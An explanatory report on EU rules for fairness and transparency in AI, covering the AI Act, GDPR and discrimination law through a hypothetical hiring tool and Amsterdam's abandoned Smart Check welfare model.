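# EU fairness and transparency rules for AI, and how far they depend on human intervention

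## What has the EU asked of AI, and whom do the rules address?

The European Union (EU) regulates artificial intelligence through several laws, which grew partly from voluntary guidelines issued in 2019. Fairness and transparency are among the values behind both the laws and the guidelines. The main law is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was amended in 2026. The others include the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, and some narrower laws on online platforms. The AI Act's main duties do not apply until December 2027, so most of the evidence on how well such rules work comes from experiments and older systems and laws.

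For example, a software company develops a tool that ranks job applicants, trains it on records of past hiring and sells it under its own name. A supermarket chain buys it. When 400 people apply to the chain for a job as store manager, the tool scores each CV and ranks the applicants. A recruiter at the chain watches the results and can change them. One applicant spent five years caring for a parent, and the tool ranks her 212th because the chain has rarely hired anyone with such a career gap.

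The AI Act calls the software company the provider, meaning the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The chain is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. The Act has no single noun for the recruiter's role, so this report uses "overseer" for the person a deployer assigns to monitor a system and intervene when needed. The applicant is an "affected person".

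These roles depend on what an organisation does with a system. If the chain's own programmers had built the tool, the chain would be both provider and deployer. A Californian company that sells the tool in the EU is a provider, just as a company in Lyon would be. An applicant who uses a chatbot to polish her CV is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

### The 2019 guidelines

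The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. In April 2019 the group presented its voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which are based on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. Explicability here means being open about what a system is for and, as far as possible, being able to explain its decisions to those affected.

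The group's idea of fairness covered both outcomes and procedure. Benefits and burdens should be distributed justly, without unfair bias or discrimination. People should also be able to contest decisions made by the system or by the humans who operate it, and to obtain redress. This procedural side depends on explicability, since the applicant at number 212 can hardly contest a score if she does not know who is responsible for it or how it was produced.

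From the four principles the group derived seven requirements. Applied to the hiring tool, they come to roughly this:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed choices of their own, and somebody can intervene in what the tool does.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the scores are accurate and repeatable, and an applicant cannot trick the tool with keywords in white text.
3. Privacy and data governance: the company and the chain protect applicants' data and check its quality.
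4. Transparency: staff can trace and explain a score, and applicants know that a machine produced it.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the developers look for unfair bias and remove it, and people with disabilities can use the application form.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: the developers consider the tool's energy use and its effects on working life.
7. Accountability: an auditor can examine the tool, and an applicant whom it has wronged can get redress.

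Human oversight is therefore a separate requirement from fairness and transparency, as well as a possible means of achieving them. The difference matters when judging whether a deployer has done enough. The chain may be satisfied that it has oversight because a recruiter is in place, but still not know whether the recruiter makes the ranking fairer.

The group then turned the requirements into questions for organisations to ask themselves. According to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, over 350 stakeholders helped pilot a prototype, and the group presented the final list on 17 July 2020 as a document and a web tool. A developer using it has to consider, for example, whether users might rely on the system too much and whether someone can safely stop it. No outside body checks the answers. The group's members declined to guarantee,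 in the disclaimer to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), that a system assessed this way would meet the seven requirements.

### The charge of ethics washing

Thomas Metzinger (2019), a German philosopher and member of the group, helped to write the guidelines and was one of their harshest critics. In slides for a European Parliament panel that March, he defined "ethics washing" as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid, deter or replace regulation. He considered the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated". By his count, 23 of the 52 experts came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and only four were philosophers. He also objected that the text no longer contained any "red lines", meaning uses of AI that the group would have declared non-negotiably off limits.

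Ursula Pachl, another member, who represented European consumer organisations, gave a similar account of how those lines disappeared in AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*. She said that industry participants had been keen to play down the risks, and that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby Digitaleurope, had made sure the term "red lines" was removed from the document. Bonefeld-Dahl did not want to comment. Both accounts come from people who lost the argument, but they agree with each other, and the term was removed.

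Metzinger went further in a newspaper article, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He added that robust AI would make an unethical company more effective at behaving unethically. Yet in the same article he judged the guidelines the best in the world on their subject, and in his slides he called them an excellent first step. He wanted binding, enforceable and democratically made rules to follow.

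The main reply to Metzinger is that the EU later legislated. The European Commission described the seven requirements as guiding its "upcoming legislative steps", and in 2021 it proposed the AI Act. Parliament and the Council, in which the member states' governments sit, adopted it in 2024. In *Recital 27* of the preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lawmakers recalled the group's "seven non-binding ethical principles" alongside the new binding rules. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that the EU opted for binding law, whereas regulators elsewhere had mostly issued guidelines and recommendations.

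The Act adopted much of the guidelines' content, though unevenly. Oversight, robustness, data governance, transparency and accountability all have recognisable counterparts in the duties for high-risk systems. Fairness has a more limited one, chiefly a duty on providers to examine their data for bias and address it. The Act leaves environmental well-being largely to voluntary codes. Some red lines returned as outright prohibitions, but lawmakers excluded military AI from the Act.

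So Metzinger's fear that the guidelines would replace regulation did not come true, but the charge of delay is harder to dismiss. A company that sells a hiring tool will first face the main binding requirements in December 2027, more than eight years after the group presented the guidelines. The guidelines can hardly be blamed for all of that delay, since the Commission proposed a law within about two years and the latest postponement has other causes, notably technical standards that were not ready.

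### Risk levels and dates

Lawmakers set different rules for different AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, its public guide to the law, distinguishes four levels of risk.

At the top are nine practices that the EU prohibits:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages
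- predicting that an individual will commit a crime, when the prediction rests only on profiling or personality
- untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, other than for medical or safety reasons
- biometric categorisation to deduce traits such as race or religion
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places, with narrow exceptions
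- generating sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

The second level is high risk. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside approval under EU safety law, or is itself such a product, as with some medical devices. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's third annex, which covers areas such as education, credit, policing, migration and employment. The Commission's example for employment is software that sorts CVs. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people. The supermarket's tool evaluates individuals from their personal data, which is profiling, so it is high-risk.

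The Commission calls the next level down limited risk, while *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service, uses the term "transparency risks". This level covers systems such as chatbots and image generators, where the main concern is that people may not realise they are dealing with a machine or with synthetic content. All other systems, such as spam filters, carry minimal or no risk, and the Act adds no particular requirements for them. Lawmakers regulated general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, outside the four levels, according to their capabilities.

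The risk level depends far more on a system's use than on its technique. Much the same method that ranks job applicants could rank songs in a minimal-risk system. More than one level can also apply to the same system. If a hiring tool includes a chatbot that interviews applicants, it is subject to both the high-risk duties and the transparency duties.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable. According to the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, the Council took its decision on the amendment on 29 June 2026, the presidents of Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. (Parliament's timeline dates the Council's decision to 29 May, which cannot be right, because Parliament only adopted its position on 16 June.) The amended timetable is as follows.

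| From | What applies | What it means for the supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions | It may not use AI to infer its employees' emotions at work, save for medical or safety reasons |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties | Applicants must be able to tell that an interview chatbot is a machine |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, on intimate images and child abuse material | No effect on hiring |
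| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses | The main duties for the hiring tool begin |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | No effect on hiring |

A large exception covers systems already in use. If the software company puts its tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply to it only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. A chain that bought the tool in 2026 and did not change it could in principle keep using it to rank applicants for years without those duties applying. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

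### The other laws

The GDPR has applied since May 2018 to nearly every organisation that processes personal data, so the supermarket already owes duties to all 400 applicants. Its Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions (those made without meaningful human involvement) that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

The Digital Services Act of 2022 covers online services such as social networks and marketplaces. These services must give users reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account. Platforms may not settle users' complaints about such decisions by automated means alone.

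The 2024 Platform Work Directive protects people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor or manage them, and only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

### Whom the duties fall on

All of these texts give duties to people and organisations, not to machines. Many requirements in the AI Act are worded as if they fell on the system itself, such as "high-risk AI systems shall be designed" in a certain way in Article 14 on human oversight. But a separate article makes the provider responsible for ensuring that the system meets those requirements, and the authorities pursue the provider when it does not. Under the GDPR, the main duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal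 data, which here is the supermarket.

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the Commission consider a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, which might then have had to compensate for damage they caused. By 2020 Parliament had turned against the idea, stating that AI systems have no legal personality, and lawmakers did not revive it in the AI Act. On this point the law is close to Metzinger's position. Although its drafters kept the phrase "trustworthy AI", they hold companies, public bodies and the people who run them accountable.

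The AI Act requires the supermarket to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it puts no separate duty on that person, here the recruiter, to catch a bad ranking. Her duties come mostly from her employment. The applicant has rights but no duties, and whether she gets a fair and understandable decision depends on several people acting in turn. The company's developers have to look for bias against people with career gaps, the chain has to choose a capable recruiter and leave her time for the work, and the recruiter has to notice that something is wrong with number 212. If they all fail, the applicant can complain, but only if she knows she has grounds to do so.

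### In the loop and on the loop

A recruiter can oversee the tool in two ways. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it, so the tool proposes invitations and rejections and the recruiter approves them before they go out. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. The recruiter could stop or change the tool's letters before midnight, but otherwise they would go out as written.

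Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe the first person as a gate and the second as a switch. They distinguish the two by whether the process can produce a decision without the person's contribution. A compulsory sign-off counts as a gate however routine it becomes, so a recruiter who approves 380 rejections with one click is still in the loop. The terms describe the person's position in the process, not how well the person does the job. Baum and Laux add that effective oversight also requires the person to have the capacity, information and authority to intervene.

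The laws do not all put the human in the same position. Baum and Laux note that many lawyers read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human in the loop, but Baum and Laux interpret the oversight in Article 14 of the AI Act as on-the-loop. The expert group warned in 2019 that human intervention in every decision is in many cases neither possible nor desirable.

What a person on the loop can change depends on when they act. A recruiter who watches the tool as it works can still save a particular application. One who reviews the logs every Friday can only change how the tool treats later applicants, because that week's letters have already been sent. A recruiter might also set limits in advance, such as forbidding the tool to mark anyone down for a career gap, and so affect every ranking without looking at any of them. Baum and Laux count all three as being on the loop, but only the first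 can alter a decision before it reaches the applicant.

The same recruiter can also be in the loop for some decisions and on the loop for others. Suppose she reads the 20 highest-ranked CVs and picks five people to interview. She is in the loop for those five invitations, since none would go out without her. For the 380 lower-ranked applicants she is on the loop at best, because she could read their CVs, but their rejections go out even if she doesn't.

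## How do developers turn fairness into a property of a system?

The company that develops a hiring tool decides which data it learns from and what it treats as a good applicant before a recruiter sees any ranking. The AI Act therefore places its main fairness duties on this company, which it calls the provider, at the design stage. Article 9 covers risk management, Article 10 covers data, and Article 15 covers accuracy. None of these articles applies to hiring tools yet, so nobody knows how strictly the authorities will interpret them.

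### What the AI Act requires of the provider

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires a risk management process that runs for the whole life of the system. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are under normal use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must repeat this as data come in from customers. Any remaining risk must be "acceptable", and the provider is the first to judge whether it is. Before selling the system, the provider must also test it against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. This should stop the provider from seeing the results first and then picking a measure on which the system does well. The article does not specify the metrics or thresholds.

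The European Commission's *Article 10* requires the data used to train and test the system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The provider must examine the data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take "appropriate measures" against any it finds. It must also state its assumptions about what the data measure. This is important for the hiring tool because the hiring records behind it show whom managers chose, not who could have done the job. A developer who overlooks the difference will build a tool that rates carers as poor store managers, when the records show only that the chain rarely hired them.

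Under Article 15, the system must have an "appropriate level of accuracy", and the provider must declare that level in the instructions for use. An overall figure can hide errors concentrated in one group. If 20 of the 400 applicants have a long career gap, a tool that misjudges all 20 and gets everyone else right is still 95 percent accurate. The European Commission's *Article 15* also covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. If the chain hires only people the tool ranks highly, and the tool then learns from those hires, the next set of records will contain even fewer carers.

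Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn these articles into questions that a developer of recruitment software can answer (*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). One practical difficulty was that many such tools now contain a large language model from another company, which may not share the information needed to show that the tool meets the high-risk requirements. The tool's developer remains responsible for meeting them even then.

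These articles do not define a fair result in numbers. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella et al., 2026) points out that neither the AI Act nor the GDPR specifies how to measure bias. That leaves the choice to providers, to the bodies writing the technical standards (which are late), and in the end to courts interpreting discrimination law. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun et al., 2025) treats this as a defect. It argues that companies cannot tell what they may be liable for and will therefore invest less, and it proposes that providers publish their fairness scores on a public platform. But a single statutory measure would suit some uses badly. For instance, if a disease is more common in one sex than the other, a diagnostic system required to find it equally often in both would necessarily make errors.

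### Two measures of fairness

Suppose the supermarket chain has 100 jobs to fill. It receives applications from 100 men and 100 women, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. One selector picks exactly the qualified people. Another picks 50 men and 50 women, taking qualified people first.

| | Perfect selector | 50 of each |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Women selected | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
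| Qualified men selected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Qualified women selected | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Unqualified people selected | None | 10 women |

The perfect selector satisfies equal opportunity, a measure that compares how often qualified members of each group are selected. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) defines it as the difference between these rates, here 60/60 − 40/40 = 0. Demographic parity compares the selection rates of whole groups, qualified or not, and on that measure the same selector has a gap of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. Selecting 50 men and 50 women closes this gap, but it rejects 10 qualified men, accepts 10 unqualified women and creates an equal opportunity gap of about 17 percentage points.

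The conflict arises even with a well-built selector. Let *q* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the chance that the selector picks a qualified applicant, and *f* the chance that it picks an unqualified one. The group's selection rate is then *tq* + *f*(1 − *q*). If *t* and *f* are the same for men and women, a stricter condition known as equalised odds, the two selection rates differ by (*t* − *f*) × (0.6 − 0.4). This difference is zero only when *t* equals *f*, which means the selector is no better than a lottery at telling qualified people from unqualified ones. So as long as the two groups differ in qualifications, a useful selector cannot have both equalised odds and equal selection rates.

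Which measure is better depends heavily on whether the figures of 60 and 40 are right. Equal opportunity, unlike demographic parity, relies on a record of who is qualified. Suppose that 10 of the women the chain recorded as unqualified could do the job. The "perfect" selector would then turn away 10 capable women and still get a perfect score on equal opportunity, because the score is based on the same faulty records. Picking 50 women would no longer mean hiring anyone unqualified, though 10 qualified men would still miss out because there are only 100 jobs. A developer who has only the records cannot tell whether they contain such errors.

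### What EU discrimination law adds

Discrimination law already applies to the supermarket, regardless of the AI Act's timetable. It forbids direct discrimination, treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. It also forbids indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral criterion puts people who share such a characteristic at a particular disadvantage. An employer can defend the criterion by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The employer's intentions are irrelevant to indirect discrimination, as *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) explains, and an organisation that uses a discriminatory tool is responsible to the victim even if it can later sue the developer.

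Under these rules, the supermarket could end up in court even with the perfect selector. A difference in selection rates is not in itself discrimination, but according to Grazioso and colleagues it may be enough for a court to presume discrimination, which the employer must then disprove. The supermarket would need to show that its idea of "qualified" matches what the job requires. That may be too easy. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) warns that a court might accept a tool's accuracy in tests as justification, and that applicants can hardly dispute the figure without knowing how the developer collected the data and trained the system.

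Picking 50 of each sex carries its own legal risk. Poe (2023), in *Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law*, argues that tools which force equal outcomes on groups with different qualifications discriminate unlawfully against members of the better-qualified group. He relies on a line of rulings by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. In *Kalanke*, the Court rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall*, it accepted a similar preference because the rule guaranteed each man an individual assessment that could override the preference. In *Abrahamsson*, a case about a Swedish professorship, it ruled out preferring a sufficiently qualified candidate of the underrepresented sex over a better-qualified one. On that reasoning, the chain could not hire 10 unqualified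 women ahead of 10 qualified men.

A hiring tool would have more freedom at an earlier stage. In *Badeck* the Court allowed a rule that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in sectors where they were underrepresented, because being invited to an interview does not decide who gets the job. A tool that draws up a shortlist could probably do something similar. These cases all concerned sex, and Poe notes that scholars disagree on how far they extend to other characteristics. Poe's argument assumes that the employer has measured qualifications correctly. If the records understate what women can do, a correction in their favour may only restore equal treatment.

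The result of a fairness test therefore does not determine whether a system is lawful. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), which deals with hiring, describes the legal assessment as case by case and treats fairness measures as useful mainly for spotting risks. Legal protection is also incomplete. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the law protects only a closed list of characteristics, and that the Court of Justice has not explicitly recognised discrimination based on a combination of them. Career gaps are not on the list, so the applicant at number 212 would have to argue that they are more common among women and that the tool's treatment of them therefore puts women at a disadvantage.

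### Why deleting the protected characteristic is not enough

Removing sex from the data may not stop a tool from favouring one sex, because other data, which researchers call proxies, can stand in for it. Career gaps, part-time work and first names all carry information about an applicant's sex, and postcodes can do the same for ethnic origin. A tool that has learned to imitate past decisions can reproduce the old preference through these proxies. Teodorescu and colleagues list the remedy of removing sex from the data as "fairness through unawareness" and warn that it can mislead.

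Deletion also makes the problem harder to find, because the company has to know which applicants are men and which are women to calculate either of the measures above. It can compare applicants by sex or age under the ordinary GDPR rules. Comparing them by ethnic origin or health requires an exception, because the GDPR generally forbids processing such "special categories" of data.

The original AI Act gave one to providers of high-risk systems only. The European Union replaced it in 2026 with a new Article 4a, under which a provider may use such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on six conditions:

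- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects them with strong security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
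- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Lawmakers extended this legal basis to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They reasoned that bias can also come from how an organisation uses a system, and that tools outside the high-risk list, such as some that assess permit applications, can discriminate too. The provision already applies, so the software company can test for ethnic bias now, in preparation for December 2027. The supermarket may also test the tool on its own applicants, but the new provision does not oblige it to. If the supermarket never asked applicants about their ethnic origin, it would lack the data for such a test. It would have to start asking or guess from something like surnames, and guessing would introduce errors.

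### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fair system before any of these duties existed. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to help decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reproduces the main account of the project, by journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city gave them several versions of the model. Such a system would probably be high-risk under the AI Act, which lists tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits.

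Until then, caseworkers had picked out suspicious applications and passed them to investigators, who could ask for bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The city found nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations. It wanted a model that would flag fewer people, be right more often and treat groups equally.

The developers chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose scores people can trace back to individual factors. They used 15 factors, including an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age, along with likely proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the plan, but the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. The city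 dropped some factors in response to the council's comments. In March 2022 the council nevertheless called for an end to the project, arguing that checking everyone by algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

Amsterdam also had to choose a measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical companion to the story, shows how much this choice mattered. Four common measures gave the following results for the first version of the model.

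| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

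The city tested this version on real applications from 2021 and 2022, and investigators then checked the flagged cases without any consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30 percent more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. Leaving out nationality and sex had not prevented these differences. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

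To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases that had not deserved it, they did the reverse. This weakened the link between a non-Western nationality and a problem with the application. The developers had to know people's nationality to do this, although the model never used it. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged both groups at almost the same rate, and in internal tests it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown, as had the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong.

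The city then piloted the model on new applications. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for Smart Check, dates the pilot to April–July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports puts it between June and August. One employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second investigated it and a third decided on the benefit. The city trained staff not to trust the model too readily.

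In the pilot, the model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding cases that deserved investigation. The bias had also returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports traces the excess flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. Raising the threshold would have fixed this. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though some of it may be chance, since each group had few wrong flags to compare.

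The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year of testing, but conceded that the city could not rule out that the model was discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city roughly estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

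### Did the safeguards work?

The city did catch the problem. It had decided in advance what to measure, tried the model on a limited number of people, and abandoned it when the results were bad. It also gave outsiders enough material to check its work, although data protection law required the city to run the journalists' tests itself and hand over only totals. Article 9 requires much the same.

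Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, draws the opposite conclusion. He said the city had done "everything that the responsible-AI world recommends" and still went ahead with a fundamentally bad idea. He had warned in a letter that reweighting by background would not protect, for example, women with a migration background, and that correcting for them might still leave those in certain postcodes worse off. There is a statistical reason to take this warning seriously. Grazioso and colleagues explain that the number of subgroups multiplies with every characteristic a developer adds, and that many soon contain too few people to give a reliable rate.

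Grazioso and colleagues argue that an audit can assess indirect discrimination before anyone suffers harm, since the legal definition covers disadvantages that a practice *would* cause. But Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that one can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred, and that optimising a system afterwards leaves the causes untouched. Amsterdam's pilot supports her first point, because the corrected model passed the city's chosen test before the pilot but failed it on live applications.

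The three employees who handled each flagged case did not prevent the bias either. Each could rescue an applicant from a wrong decision, but only after the model had exposed that person to scrutiny, and nobody could tell from a single file that women were getting more wrong flags than men. The city learned that by adding up the results from all the cases. The software company would find this harder. Amsterdam built and used the model itself and could investigate whether a flag was right, but a company that sells a hiring tool depends on its customers for results. Neither it nor the supermarket will ever find out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

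Stopping the model did not make the process fair, because the work went back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, and added that the council had always said so. The city has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

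## What does transparency require, and what can people do with the information?

The applicant at number 212 receives a short rejection letter. She cannot tell from it that a tool ranked her, that her career gap counted against her or that nobody read her CV. EU law provides for informing three groups: the organisation that uses a system, the public that comes across it, and the people it helps make decisions about. The main duties in the hiring example are as follows.

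| Who informs whom | What they must say | From |
|---|---|---|
| Software company to supermarket | What the tool is for, how accurate it is and where it fails | 2 December 2027 |
| Software company to anyone its chatbot interviews | That they are dealing with a machine | 2 August 2026 |
| Supermarket to all applicants | That it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them | 2 December 2027 |
| Supermarket to an applicant who asks, under the GDPR | How it reached an automated decision | May 2018 |
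| Supermarket to an applicant who asks, under the AI Act | What part the tool played, and the main elements of the decision | Unclear |

### Instructions for the supermarket

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the software company to design the tool so that the supermarket can interpret its rankings and use them appropriately. The company must also supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". These must explain the tool's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, what could make the tool less accurate, and how foreseeable misuse could threaten people's rights. They must also describe the human oversight measures, the maintenance the tool needs and any changes the company has already planned.

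Good instructions might include a warning that few people with career gaps appear in the training records, so the tool's scores for them are unreliable. The recruiter could then read every CV with a career gap herself. Although the applicant would never see this disclosure, it could help her more than any other in the Act, because the supermarket would receive it before the tool ranked anyone.

But the company may never write that warning. Article 13 requires performance figures on specific groups only "when appropriate", and a company that never compared carers with other applicants has no figure to give. The supermarket would then read that the tool is 95 percent accurate and have little reason to worry. The supermarket would also struggle to explain a ranking to an applicant, since it knows only what the company has told it.

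### Notices to the public

Article 50 sets four transparency duties. Providers must make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, and must mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. They must also label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

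These duties cover only part of the hiring tool. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include chatbots but exclude back-end systems that support decisions without talking to anyone. Article 50 therefore requires that applicants be told they are dealing with a machine when the tool's chatbot interviews them, but not that they be told anything when the tool ranks their CVs. A separate duty on deployers, in Article 26(11), will fill this gap in December 2027.

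The Commission accepts various forms of notice, such as a plain sentence at the start of a chat or a spoken statement at the start of a call. The notice must come no later than the first interaction and be accessible to people with disabilities. Mentioning the AI in the terms and conditions, calling the chatbot an "assistant", or announcing somewhere on the website that its services use AI is not enough. Stating that the system "uses LLMs" is also insufficient, because many people would not understand what that means for them.

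Human involvement can remove the need for a notice. If the recruiter properly reviews a reply drafted by the chatbot and sends it herself, nobody has to tell the applicant that a machine wrote it. According to the Commission, it does not count if a person could step in but doesn't, so a recruiter on the loop would not be enough. Publishers have a similar exception for AI-generated text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. In both cases, the reader cannot tell how careful the review was.

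The guidelines are not binding, and their formal status is slightly unclear. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, approved only their content. They were to apply once the Commission had formally adopted them in all languages. The download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), describes them as adopted, but after its update of 5 November it offered them in every official EU language except Romanian.

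A voluntary code of practice gives more detail on marking and labelling, but not on chatbot notices. Independent experts drafted it. It appeared on 10 June 2026 and includes an optional EU icon for labels, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate. Signatories can therefore rely on it to show that they comply, whereas other companies must convince the authorities that their own methods work. The Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

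Providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had extra time, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended articles. There is therefore hardly any evidence yet on how well the marks work in practice.

An Article 50 notice may help someone who would otherwise trust a synthetic voice on the phone. It helps the job applicant less. The article gives her no right to a human interviewer, so she has to answer the machine's questions or give up on the job.

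### Explanations on request

The GDPR has a stronger right for people affected by solely automated decisions. Under Article 15, a person can ask the organisation for "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The organisation normally has one month to answer. Under Articles 13 and 14, it should also have disclosed the automated decision-making without being asked. The person can then contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

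The AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions made by people. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, are exempt. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

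In the hiring example, the two rights would probably protect different people. The 15 applicants whose CVs the recruiter read but who were not invited could use Article 86, because she based her decision on the tool's ranking. The 380 whose CVs she never opened could use the GDPR, because the decision about them was probably solely automated. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that this may limit its practical effect. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively.

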